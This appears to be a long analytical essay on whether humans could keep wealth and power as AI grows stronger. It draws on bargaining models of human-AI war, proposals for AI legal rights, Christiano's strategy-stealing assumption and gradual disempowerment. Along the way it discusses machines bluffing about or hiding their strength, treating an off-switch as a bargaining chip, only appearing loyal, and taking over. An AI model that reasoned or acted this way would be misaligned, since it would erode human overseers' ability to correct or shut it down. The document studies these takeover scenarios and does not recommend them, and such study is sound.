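People might hope to trade with machines for the sunlight they need. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. This principle, called comparative advantage, seems to imply that machines will always have a reason to trade with people.

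In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia takes 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. If each country makes its own thirty hot dogs and thirty buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes thirty extra buns and trades them for fifteen of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries eat as much as before, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

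The calculation assumes that the Sylvanians will survive and keep their land. It shows that Freedonia does better by trading with them than by ignoring them, but it doesn't compare trade with conquest. Suppose a woman lives on a field where machines could produce $50,000 worth of goods a year, and the most useful thing she can make for them is worth $1,000. The machines gain by trading with her, but they would gain much more by taking the field.

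Horses could still pull carts after the tractor arrived, and they presumably had a comparative advantage at something, but their work was often worth less than their feed. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1960, and most of the horses that remain are kept because people like them.

Comparative advantage can set the terms of trade between people and machines only while something else stops the machines from taking what people have. Kindness might stop them. Courts that other machines rely on, or agreements backed by force, might also stop them if the machines would lose more by taking people's property than they would gain.

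## Property rights for machines and bargaining in place of war

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a "libertarian utopia" in which people and machines share the Earth under the same property law. Machine zones contain factories and computers but no living things. In mixed zones, people live and trade among robots, uploaded minds and human-machine hybrids. Human-only zones ban enhanced people and machines as intelligent as humans, so life there resembles the present but is richer. A family in a mixed zone that sold one field to the machines might live on the proceeds for good.

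The borders move whenever somebody sells land, and machines would presumably do most of the buying. If people sold 1% of their remaining land each year, they would have sold half of it in 69 years without anyone breaking the law. Tegmark questioned whether minds far cleverer and stronger than people would go on respecting human property rights, given that people do not respect a mole's claim to a lawn.

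Hanson hoped that machines would protect human property because they would need the same courts. Another approach is to ask when two parties who want the same things, and don't care about each other at all, would still rather make a deal than fight.

### The deals that beat fighting

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies a model of war that the political scientist James Fearon published in 1995. Two sides want shares of a fixed amount of resources. They can agree on how to divide the resources or fight for all of them, but fighting uses some of them up.

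Suppose humans would win a war against machines with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 of what is at stake by fighting. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to humans and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to machines. Humans will accept any share above 0.5 and machines any share above 0.3, so both sides prefer a deal that gives humans between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* explains that such a range always exists, whatever the odds, as long as war causes losses.

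This is more encouraging for peace than for property. If the law gave humans 0.9 of everything, machines would hold 0.1 but could expect 0.3 from fighting, so they would have reason to overturn the law. In this model, a deed protects its owner only if her side could win roughly as much by force as it holds by law. Tegmark's map would therefore have to change as the balance of power changed.

In Fearon's model, wars happen anyway for two main reasons. The sides may disagree about who would win, or one of them may be unable to commit to keeping the deal.

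If humans and machines disagree about who would win a war, there may be no deal that both would accept. Suppose humans put their chance of winning at 0.6 and machines put their own at 0.7. If humans then insist on at least 0.5 of the total and machines on at least 0.6, no split satisfies both. Goldstein thinks people and machines are especially likely to misjudge the odds in this way. Armies usually know something about each other from earlier wars and from counting tanks, but no one has fought a war against AI. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test can't be used to calculate its chance of victory, and nobody knows how well weapons designed to kill people would work against software. He also expects many people to assume that machines will always be docile, and people who are certain their side would win have little reason to bargain.

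Better testing would help, as would studying how AI systems reach their decisions, but each side also gains by bluffing. A machine has a reason to exaggerate its strength if it wants a larger share, and to hide its strength if it fears an early attack. Human inspectors would have to detect both kinds of bluff.

### The promise a rising power cannot make

Suppose both sides agree about the odds, but also know that humans' chance of winning will soon fall from 0.6 to 0.1. Once it has fallen, machines can expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war, so they will never let humans have more than 0.2. They might sincerely promise today to leave humans half, but nothing will make them keep that promise later. This is a commitment problem, and it can cause a war that both sides would have liked to avoid.

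Whether a shift in power leads to war depends on how fast the odds of winning change. Assume that a war settles ownership for good, that its damage is lasting, and that both sides value all the later years together at ten times the present one. Fighting now is worth 0.5 a year to humans, or 5.5 in total. If their chance of winning collapses within a year, the most they can get from peace is everything this year and 0.2 in each later year, which comes to 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3. Humans would therefore do better to fight now, even if machines offered them the whole world for the first year.

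If the chance falls more slowly, humans lose less by waiting, because they could still fight next year on nearly the same terms. Let *s* be the fall in the first year. If machines will later offer humans only as much as fighting would then get them, the share that humans need this year is:

0.5 + 10 × *s*

| Time for humans' chance to fall steadily from 0.6 to 0.1 | Fall in the first year | Share humans need this year to prefer peace |
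|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 | 5.5 (impossible) |
| 5 years | 0.1 | 1.5 (impossible) |
| 10 years | 0.05 | 1 (everything) |
| 20 years | 0.025 | 0.75 |
| 50 years | 0.01 | 0.6 |

The figures would change if machines made better offers later, or if people cared less about the distant future, but the pattern would stay the same. It gives a precise reason to want a gradual transition. Goldstein reports a similar result from a 1996 paper by Fearon, who argued that rational parties can often avoid war by bargaining during a continuous shift in power. A slow change keeps the peace but doesn't preserve the human share, which ends up between 0 and 0.2 in every row of the table.

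Goldstein expects the shift to be uneven. AI systems improve fairly predictably on average as developers add data and computing power, but some abilities have appeared suddenly, and machines that improve other machines could speed up the shift. Sudden jumps in test scores can mislead, since a model that gets nine steps out of ten right scores zero on an all-or-nothing test and then seems to leap when it gets the tenth. But a small improvement can also have a sudden practical effect, for example if it enables a program that could almost break into a power grid to succeed.

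States have attacked rivals to keep them from growing stronger. Some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 partly to stop Russia from overtaking it, and Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. For humans today, an early attack on a machine could mean just switching it off or retraining it, which is easy while humans are clearly stronger. The model therefore seems to imply that humans should stop dangerous machines early, but it treats humanity as a single player. In practice, a company earns money from a machine that humanity as a whole might want to stop, and it could lose customers to competitors if it stopped alone.

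Some bargains change how much power each side has in later ones. The Golan Heights, which Israel took from Syria in 1967, are high ground, so whoever holds them has an advantage in the next dispute. Goldstein thinks a machine's off-switch is similar. A machine that agrees to have one weakens its position in every later negotiation, while humans who agree to remove it, or to let the machine improve itself, weaken theirs. A compromise would still shift power, but by less.

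Machines might be better than people at keeping promises. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot, and use them in bargaining with one another. A program could, for instance, let the other side inspect the code that will make its future decisions. This would largely solve the commitment problem if humans could understand the code and be sure that the machine would never replace it. At present they can do neither with large AI systems. If machines could check each other's promises but humans could not, machines might make firm agreements among themselves while humans still had to rely on trust.

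### Few places to stop

Even enemies who fail to avoid a war can often limit it. According to the economist Thomas Schelling, they do this with focal points, which are solutions that stand out so clearly that people settle on them without discussion. For example, if several players each have to write down a positive whole number and win a prize only if they all match, most write 1. In war, the shore of an island is a natural place to stop because it is an obvious line, whereas an army that halts halfway up the island could just as well have gone another mile.

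Such limits work best when both sides have something similar to lose, because each spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. Goldstein argues that machines may have no cities or civilians, since any general-purpose AI could join the fighting. They may also have no homeland. Distance makes two armies safer from each other, but an AI may be running in data centres on several continents at once. Some of these may be inside human cities, where humans could hardly bomb them without killing people nearby.

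Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, so that any conflict could stop at its border. He also revives a proposal from the physicist Leo Szilard, who wanted nuclear powers to publish lists of what they would destroy in response to each attack. Humans could announce, for example, which computing cluster they would destroy for each city the AI systems destroyed.

These ideas would make Tegmark's zones useful for more than property. Machines could lose a zone, and its border is a conspicuous place to stop. But a machine that keeps copies elsewhere loses little when one cluster is destroyed, so humans and machines would value the same exchange very differently. An Antarctic state would also begin without power stations or chip factories, and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bars new territorial claims there. The border would matter most if machines depended on what was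 behind it, but they would have good reason to avoid that dependence.

### Making peace pay

All of this treats the quantity of resources as fixed. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) try to change that by letting the two sides trade. They propose giving capable AI systems the legal rights to make contracts, own property, and sue people who harm them. They think this would make people safer, and do not argue that machines are conscious or deserve these rights.

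Salib and Goldstein begin with a machine that has goals of its own and no rights. Its owner may delete or retrain it, and the police and courts will support the owner. The machine can't earn anything towards its own goals, because everything it produces belongs to somebody else. It also has nothing to lose, so the threat of punishment does not deter it. They represent this with made-up payoffs, where a human "attack" includes shutting the machine down or changing its goals.

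| | Humans attack | Humans leave machines alone |
|---|---|---|
| Machines attack | 1,000 each | Machines 5,000, humans 0 |
| Machines leave humans alone | Machines 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and machines face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If humans attack, a machine gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by waiting. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by waiting. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

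Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be deleted would be fragile. A machine will accept working for humans only if it keeps at least the payoff of 1,000 it expects from fighting. Humans will prefer to keep it working only if they get more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Both conditions can hold when there is 5,000 to divide, but not if launching an attack used up more resources and left a total of 3,999. Humans also lose whatever the right gives the machine, so the machine has reason to expect them to revoke it.

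Humans and machines couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because if either side broke it, there would be no court left to hear the case. But courts can enforce small contracts. A machine might design a vaccine in return for an hour on somebody's computers, then make another deal the next day. It also needs property rights, because otherwise its owner could confiscate what it earned, and the right to sue, because otherwise anyone could threaten to wreck it to get a better deal.

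In Salib and Goldstein's model, each of these trades is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a successful surprise attack. The more the two sides expect to trade in future, the more they would lose from an attack.

More trades may not be enough to secure peace if the sides care less about later gains, though the paper claims they generally will be. If each trade is worth 0.1% less to them than the one before, the total can never exceed 3,000, however many trades they make. Frequent trading helps, because a machine that makes thousands of deals a day needn't be very patient. The bigger problem is that the prize for attacking stays at 5,000 while both sides grow rich. In a real economy, a successful attacker would also take the factories and savings those trades had produced, though it would lose whatever only living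 humans could have gone on supplying.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the proposal depends on human work, or something else humans supply, staying valuable. They think it could, even if machines were better at everything, depending on what machines were short of. If machines were short of computer chips, they might pay people to maintain the racks and save the chips for harder problems, since people don't need chips to live. If they were short of energy, feeding people would use energy that the machines could use themselves, and Salib and Goldstein expect the machines would take it and let people starve. They hope that clever machines would invent a way out of the shortage, but that might take a while, and people would have to survive in the meantime.

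They also point to evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have since had less religious conflict, and in one experiment Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of trade between countries link it to peace. But this evidence comes from groups of people who could all keep producing things the others wanted, and none of whom was about to become vastly stronger than the rest. Trade also failed to prevent war between Germany and Russia in 1914, when Germany was Russia's largest trading partner.

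Even in the model, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each side expects the other to attack, attacking first is still best. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total to each side, a machine should choose peace when it thinks humans are at least 50% likely to do the same. If peaceful trade is worth 10,000, about 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, before machines are dangerous. Humans would then be giving up profits they could have taken by force, which should convince machines that the offer is sincere.

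### Machines in present law

Courts and legislatures have so far treated AI systems as property, with neither rights nor duties of their own. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that a machine could not be the author of a picture under copyright law, partly because an author must be able to own property. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or managing companies. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but in 2020 it said that giving AI legal personality was unnecessary.

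A legal person does not have to be human, however. Companies own property, sign contracts and sue people, and Salib and Goldstein use them as their main precedent. An AI could already do much of this through a company it ran. Since 2021, Wyoming has let algorithms manage some companies. Such a company still needs a human or another legal person as a member, and in most American states a limited liability company with no members soon has to dissolve. But an owner who signs whatever the software gives him adds little human control. AIs could therefore own property in practice well before any legislature voted to allow it.

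The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the *Guardian* in December 2025 that giving AI systems rights would be a mistake, because it could prevent people from shutting them down. Salib and Goldstein reply to a similar worry by saying that if machines with rights did something terrifying, people would unite against them and the rights would probably not get in the way. This reply weakens the rest of their argument, in which machines stay peaceful because they trust humans to respect their rights. Machines would have less reason to trust humans who could easily cancel those rights. A rule that a machine loses its rights only after it attacks someone would be more consistent with the argument, but it would not address Bengio's concern, because he wants people to be able to act before an attack.

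An alternative is to give machines duties without rights. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter argued in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should train AI agents to obey the law, much as Moravec wanted to write corporate law into his companies' motives. If this training works, machines do not need wages to behave well. Rights are insurance in case it doesn't. The first to pay for that insurance would be the companies that spent billions of dollars building the machines and expected to keep what the machines earned.

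### When machines own most things

The most obvious objection to machine property is that machines would end up with nearly all of it. They could work without sleep, live on very little and reinvest the rest. Suppose machines begin with 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 30% a year while humans' grows by 5%. Machines will own half of everything after about 22 years and nine-tenths after about 32. By then humans will be nearly five times as rich as when they started, so they may not mind, unless machines have also bid up the price of land and food.

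Salib and Goldstein consider the more violent version of this worry, in which machines use their money to buy weapons or computing power and then attack. They argue that weak machines are easy to control with or without rights, and that rights would not restrain machines that could destroy humanity without losing anything ("We are dead either way"). Rights make a difference only for machines of intermediate power. Without rights, those machines and humans are already in the prisoner's dilemma and likely to fight, so in most cases rights either prevent the war or merely postpone it.

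The authors concede that postponing a war could be worse than fighting now, because a machine that humans might have defeated could use the extra years to become too strong to defeat. They propose attaching duties to the machines' rights. The law could forbid machines from improving themselves without human supervision and from buying weapons or political influence. It could also require them to report what they use their computing power for. Fines could depend on how much a violation helped the machine gain power, even if it had not yet hurt anyone. The authors would also deny machines any general right to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve themselves.

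An advantage of letting machines own property is that fines can then deter them, but only if humans can still collect the fines. The duties would also be hard to police once a machine owned computers and could run what it liked on them, because whether it was doing more work or making more copies of itself might depend mostly on how the activity was described.

The reply deals with war but leaves the peaceful version of the objection largely unanswered. Humans could keep a larger share by taxing machine wealth, since the argument for machine property rights does not require machines to have the vote. Under the same argument, however, extreme taxes would make the other rights worthless and so bring back the reason to fight.

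Fearon's model suggests that letting machines buy most of the world might help keep them peaceful. When humans have a 0.1 chance of winning a war, machines can expect 0.8 of the world from fighting, so they will accept a human share of up to 0.2. If they have already bought nine-tenths of the world, they have nothing to gain by fighting for the rest. But if a law has kept half of it in human hands, machines have only 0.5 and can expect to gain by fighting.

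Humans could keep more of the world by making war more damaging to machines. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the world's production of advanced chips if machines attacked, which would hurt machines much more than people. If it raised machines' losses from war from 0.1 to 0.4, they could expect only 0.5 from fighting, and humans could keep up to half the world even with a 0.1 chance of winning. The machines would know this, so they would value disabling the system almost as much as winning the war.

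## Keeping a share of the future: Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption

Suppose that humans and the machines that serve them control 99% of the world's resources, and unaligned AI, meaning machines with goals their makers did not intend, controls the other 1%. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, suggests that humans might then hope to end up with at least 99% of the universe's resources, on average. He reasons that a group of humans with similar resources can copy whatever unaligned AI does to gain lasting influence. If it gets rich by covering a desert with solar panels, people can have their own machines cover another desert and keep the profits.

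In Christiano's model, humans keep resources, and they also keep military power because most of the world's machines work for them. Their share therefore doesn't depend on unaligned machines respecting borders or property rights, as it does in Moravec's and Hanson's models. Christiano notes that a majority this large could often stop the minority from doing something harmful. But the model requires humans to have machines as capable as their rivals' and to keep those machines loyal.

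### From board games to coalitions

The name comes from game theory. In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, and each tries to connect her own two sides of the board. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could place a stone anywhere, then follow that strategy as if she were the second player. If the strategy called for a space she had already filled, she could again play anywhere. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so she would always win too, which is impossible. The second player therefore has no such strategy, and because Hex cannot end in a draw, the first player must have one, although the proof doesn't show what it is.

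In *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, Jessica Taylor proves a related result for games in which many players move at once and divide a fixed total, under rules that treat every player alike. If one player out of a hundred is hostile, the other 99 can each use the same strategy as the hostile player, including the same odds if it chooses moves at random. Because all hundred then play the same way, each can expect a hundredth of the total, and the 99 together can expect 99%. More generally, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1, can secure an expected (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total.

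A smaller majority may get less than its proportional share. In a simple game, five people each choose red or blue, and everyone in the larger group pays a dollar to everyone in the smaller one. Two friends agree to choose different colours. If the other three all choose red, the friend on blue collects $4 and the friend on red pays $1. If the three split two and one, one friend collects $3 and the other pays $2. Either way, the friends gain and the other three lose as a group, despite being the majority. The three can't all copy the friends' strategy because they can't divide into pairs without leaving somebody over, whereas 99 people facing one person can each copy that person's strategy.

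Taylor also points out that real strategies depend on a player's circumstances. Someone with a mine beside a port can get rich by shipping ore, but that plan is useless to someone with a desert. People therefore need to copy the way a rival turns its situation into a plan, rather than the plan itself. Christiano has something similar in mind, explaining in the comments below his post that a human's machine would use whatever procedure the rival had used to find its strategy, rather than watch the rival and imitate it. Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on AI alignment, suggested "strategy matching" as a better name than "strategy stealing".

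### Influence to spend later

Christiano's claim is about flexible influence, which people can acquire now and decide how to use later. He thinks flexibility matters because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. Money, energy and trustworthy machines all provide this kind of influence. A factory that can make only paperclips provides it only if somebody will buy the paperclips.

The field's stock example of an alien goal is a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips. For a long time, it would buy land, build power stations and protect them, much as people would if they wanted to fill the universe with gardens. People could therefore copy its plan and change only the last step. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* adds that making the paperclips doesn't threaten anyone else's share. If people accidentally hand a tenth of their power to such a machine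 and it turns that tenth into paperclips, they lose a tenth of the future, but the paperclips don't help the machine take the rest.

Christiano's starting point is demanding, because humans must already have capable and loyal machines when unaligned ones begin to compete. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was unsure how the world would get there. He mostly worried that developers would fail to align AI and use it anyway, in which case unaligned machines would probably get most of the resources from the start. He thought the 99% figure could make sense in a gradual transition with many actors, if developers had mostly solved alignment but a few unaligned systems still appeared through accident or malice.

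A gradual transition also gives people time to catch up, so the model can still hold if they lag briefly behind a rival, whereas a fast transition allows hardly any lag. Suppose a rival with 1 unit of resources finds a way to double them every month, while humans hold 99 units and take seven months to find the same method. If human resources stay flat in the meantime, the rival reaches 128 units and humans lose their majority. If doubling takes two years instead, the rival grows by only about 22% in those seven months.

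### Owners who cannot follow the game

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He concludes that it "isn't really true" but is close enough that people can basically act as if it were, while studying the failures. Of the 23 readers who put a probability on that conclusion beside the post, only four went above 50%, and the median was 28%. These readers follow the subject closely, but they chose to respond and are not a representative sample.

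Christiano thinks the most important way the assumption could fail is if people cannot align AI. If every very clever machine ended up trying to make paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips.

Partial success could also leave humans behind. Their machines might be loyal but slower, because people have to check the work or forbid useful methods they do not understand. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares this to two investment firms that start with $50 each. If one doubles its money every year and the other triples it, the faster firm owns more than 98% of the total after ten years.

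Wei Dai thinks there is a more basic conflict between keeping a machine under control and letting it compete. A corrigible AI, one that lets its owner correct it, has to respect her wishes even when she is making a mistake. He compares the owner to someone playing chess against a superhuman machine. She can know that her opponent is getting better positions but be unable to stop it, unless she hands every move to a machine of her own that plays only to win.

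Christiano replied that an owner would ask her machine to make money and ensure that she stayed in control of her company and its profits, rather than give it a detailed order such as starting a car company. Wei Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing described much narrower requests, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected Christiano of switching between narrow requests, which make an AI sound safe, and broad ones, which make it sound competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow examples described a step in training, and that the finished machine would pursue what its owner would want on reflection.

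That answer removes the contradiction, but it leaves the owner with little control in practice. She has told a machine to acquire influence on her behalf, by methods she can't follow, and it decides what she would want if she thought longer. She is much like Hanson's human shareholders, who must hire fast minds to watch other fast minds. She keeps her share if training has made the machine loyal, but if it only looks loyal, she may not find out until she tries to use what it has acquired.

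Christiano says he is particularly concerned that people will choose to give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. A 99% majority could shrink quickly this way without any contest.

### Goals with a head start

Even if developers can align AI with any goal, some goals may be easier to pursue. Lukas Finnveden commented that several of the failures Christiano describes share a pattern, in which it is easier to build machines and institutions for goals that are easy to check. A company can see every quarter whether a machine has raised profits, but a parent may wait twenty years to learn whether a machine tutor has helped her child become a good adult. Institutions built around easily measured goals could then outgrow the rest and stop serving people. Christiano worries less about this than about AI, because he thinks present institutions are much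 weaker than the humans who run and own them.

Simple goals may also make cooperation easier. Several unaligned machines could specify their goals exactly, agree on a compromise and run their resources as one large enterprise. Humans, whose wishes are vague and changing, might remain divided into many small enterprises. If large enterprises are much more efficient, the machines' minority share would grow faster.

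Christiano suggests that humans could pool their resources and hold a lottery for control of them. For example, ten towns with equal holdings could run one enterprise together and later draw lots, giving each town a one-in-ten chance to decide how everything is used. He would let the towns grow wiser and bargain with one another before they knew who had won. The lottery is fair on average, but the losing towns would lose permanently, and many people would surely prefer a small certain share. The towns could instead divide the proceeds equally or give every town a veto over certain uses.

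Human goals also change from one generation to the next. Christiano thinks this is the most important way strategy-stealing has failed in the past. A sixteenth-century nobleman with particular wishes for the twenty-first century had almost no way to secure them, even though humans still own everything. Christiano is not very worried, because each generation has inherited the world from an earlier one and he thinks it is reasonable to pass it on. He would be less comfortable if genetic engineering changed what people want.

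### Bodies, threats and persuasion

A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people rely on. People couldn't answer with the same threat, because the machine doesn't need food, air or a tolerable climate. Christiano notes that machines could instead be the more vulnerable side, since they depend on power stations and chip factories. As an extreme measure, people could put themselves in cold storage until the danger passed. He thinks that would work, though most people would hate a world where it was necessary, and he considers such a world very unlikely.

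Taylor's proof breaks down when players can destroy what they are dividing, because the total is no longer fixed. Christiano imagines that 99% of agents want one thing and 1% want another, and that the small group threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't copy this, because it wants the world to survive. If the threat has probability *p* of being real, the majority can expect to keep 99 × (1 − *p*) percent of the world by refusing and 50% by giving in, so giving in looks better once *p* is above about 49.5%. But every other small group would then see what a threat can win, so the majority would do far better to prevent anyone from acquiring such weapons. Christiano is unsure how serious this problem is but says it could be a big deal.

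Reckless agents have a related advantage, since they can use profitable technologies that might kill everyone. Christiano thinks deliberate attempts at extinction are a bigger danger than accidents. Wei Dai replied that some people want to end all life to stop suffering and could build machines to do it. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage. Finnveden added that small groups have less reason to pay for shared safety, because if a large group pays to protect the planet, a small group benefits equally and can spend its own money on growth.

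Machines could also change what people want without physically harming them. If a machine's goal is to do whatever a woman named Ana wants, a rival can persuade Ana instead of defeating the machine. She could protect herself by speaking to others only under careful controls, but Christiano expects people to find it much harder to give up human company than to avoid physical dangers. Persuasion may also favour some values over others. It might be easier to talk people into a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than into a subtle set of values with many exceptions. People with subtle values could not copy that strategy, even with equally persuasive machines.

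Moral scruples can also put people at a disadvantage. Wei Dai suggests that the fastest way to gain resources might involve creating large numbers of suffering minds, and that an unaligned AI might choose such a strategy because humans would refuse to copy it. Christiano doubts that an AI could arrange this on purpose, but he accepts that agents without scruples could pull ahead unless the majority agreed to stop them. Such an agreement would require humans to act together, which is different from copying a strategy.

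*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) argues that the game-theoretic idea almost never applies directly to AI and that making Christiano's assumption true is practically impossible. This is too pessimistic if humans start with 99%, because they could prevent many of the failures by force while they are still strong. The warning is fair if they start with 60%, because policing and copying would then be less reliable.

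### Spending part of the return

People want things besides influence over the distant future, such as food, holidays and children. In Christiano's example, an AI with 1% of resources devotes all of them to the long run, while humans devote a tenth of theirs, so the AI ends up with roughly 10% of the influence. He calls this a "one-time advantage", but it can compound.

Suppose both sides earn 30% a year, with returns added continuously. Machines start with 1 unit of wealth and reinvest everything, so after *t* years they have *e*^(0.30*t*). Humans start with 99 units and consume a tenth of their return, so their wealth grows at 27% and reaches 99 × *e*^(0.27*t*). The ratio of human to machine wealth is:

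99 × *e*^(0.27*t*) ÷ *e*^(0.30*t*) = 99 × *e*^(−0.03*t*)

The ratio of human to machine wealth falls to 1 when *t* = ln(99) ÷ 0.03, or after about 153 years. Machines then own half of everything, although human wealth has grown throughout and nobody has stolen anything or made a bad investment.

People who live on their investments, as nearly everyone would in Hanson's economy, might consume far more than a tenth of the return.

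| Part of their return that humans consume | Years until machines own half | Human wealth by then, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 153 | 9 × 10^17 times |
| A quarter | 61 | 970,000 times |
| Half | 31 | 99 times |
| Three-quarters | 20 | 4.6 times |
| All | 15 | The same |

The top row is physically doubtful. By the time machines owned half of all wealth, the total would have grown by a factor of about 2 × 10^18, but the Sun gives off only about 19 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. If wealth requires power in proportion, growth would reach that limit after about 112 years, when humans still owned 77%. If growth then stopped, the human share would stop falling. The limit would not protect people who consumed half their return, because machines would own half long before growth reached it.

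The advantage Christiano describes is a one-time one if some people reinvest as much as machines do. Suppose a tenth of human wealth belongs to families who reinvest everything, while all other families spend their whole return. The saving families start with 9.9 units to the machines' 1 and keep that ratio as long as both earn the same return. Humans' share of total wealth would never fall below about 91%, but almost all of that share would eventually belong to the saving families. Trammell and Patel likewise expect that full automation will probably leave the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors in control of "all the galaxies". They note that large fortunes also tend to earn higher returns, partly because they cost less to manage per dollar invested.

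Families may not be able to stay that patient for a century, since one generation of heavy spenders would undo much of the saving. Christiano wrote about very long-run prospects in an earlier essay, *Why might the future be good?* *Should we expect the future to be good* challenges all three premises of his argument, including that people with long-term values gain influence, and concludes that the future's value is deeply uncertain.

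A majority could also protect its share by taxing savers, as Christiano suggests. In the example where humans consume a tenth of their return, a 10% tax on machines' returns would cut the machines' growth from 30% to 27% and hold the ratio at 99 to 1, even if the government wasted the revenue. If humans consumed half, the tax would have to be 50%. Voters would need to impose the tax while they could still collect it.

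### A smaller share of a larger world

Whether the falling share matters depends on what people want to buy. In the row where humans consume half their return, their wealth and income are both 99 times larger after 31 years, so they can afford far more medicine, machinery and travel than before. If factories can make more of these things, a machine's larger fortune doesn't reduce how much humans can buy.

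The share matters when supply is fixed or when two sides are in a contest. At an auction for a single painting, a woman whose savings have grown a hundredfold will lose to a rival whose savings have grown ten-thousandfold. Rising land prices can hurt people in the same way. In a war, a side whose army has grown tenfold in a year is in a weaker position than before if the enemy's has grown a thousandfold.

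But a declining share need not lead to war. In Fearon's model, if the machines' wealth rises along with their military strength, they may gain nothing by breaking the peace, so humans could keep a small part of a very rich world.

People also disagree about how much of the distant future is enough. One percent of the Milky Way is at least a billion stars. That could satisfy someone who mainly wants her descendants to live safely and well, and she could reasonably give up much of the human share for a firm guarantee of keeping the rest. But someone who thinks every additional happy life matters as much as the last would see that trade as losing nearly everything.

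## What happens when machines no longer need people

Most of the arrangements described so far work better if change is slow, because people need time to pass tax laws, buy shares and write rules into machines. But a slow transition could also do harm. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that AI could push people out of power without a coup or a plot, by doing their jobs better and more cheaply. Companies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they could not run without them. This dependence has protected people, mostly without their noticing, and they lose that protection once machines can replace them.

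### What being needed has bought

Suppose a mining company runs the only clinic in a remote town. The owners may be kind, but they also pay for the clinic because sick miners can't dig. If robots replace the miners, the clinic only costs the company money, and the company can close it without anyone becoming crueller.

Kulveit and colleagues think much of society works like this clinic. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also just by being needed. The researchers think that being needed matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has lived in a society that didn't need people.

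In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has made up around 60% for more than a century. The economy therefore consists mostly of people making things for other people. If machines do the work, workers lose that income, and companies have less reason to make what workers want. Firms that keep people checking every decision lose business to firms that don't. Firms may also stop training people well before machines can replace them. A law firm that expects software to do its junior work in five years might stop hiring juniors now, and in twenty years it would have few experienced lawyers left to check the software.

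Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, so even a dictator has to keep them fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues say the need for educated workers helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. A government with robot police and an income from AI companies would need its citizens even less than the oil states Moravec admired need theirs.

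Ideas and customs have also depended on people. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade having children, had thousands of followers in the nineteenth century and have almost none now. Kulveit and colleagues see this as a limit on the harm a belief can do, because a belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. The limit would not apply to a belief that machines wrote, spread and read. As an early and harmless example, they mention "Sydney", a moody personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A short prompt can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

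### Why one institution may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments may fail to protect people from the economy, and public opinion may fail to protect them from governments, because the economy also influences governments and governments also influence public opinion. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking, and AI companies could do the same with much larger profits.

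A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes machines and pays everyone an income, it makes up for the lost wages but leaves people in the same position as Moravec's pensioners, relying on a government that no longer needs them.

One story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* shows how the declines could reinforce each other. Robots that listen patiently become people's friends, and many people come to think the robots deserve rights. Politicians promise to do whatever their AI advisers recommend, and the economy improves. Robots then become legal persons, and soon they are most of the workers, customers and voters. One region after another covers its farmland with solar panels because they earn more than crops. People protest, but they are a poor minority, and most of them starve, though nobody planned it. The robots' votes speed up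 the process in this story, but the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't depend on them.

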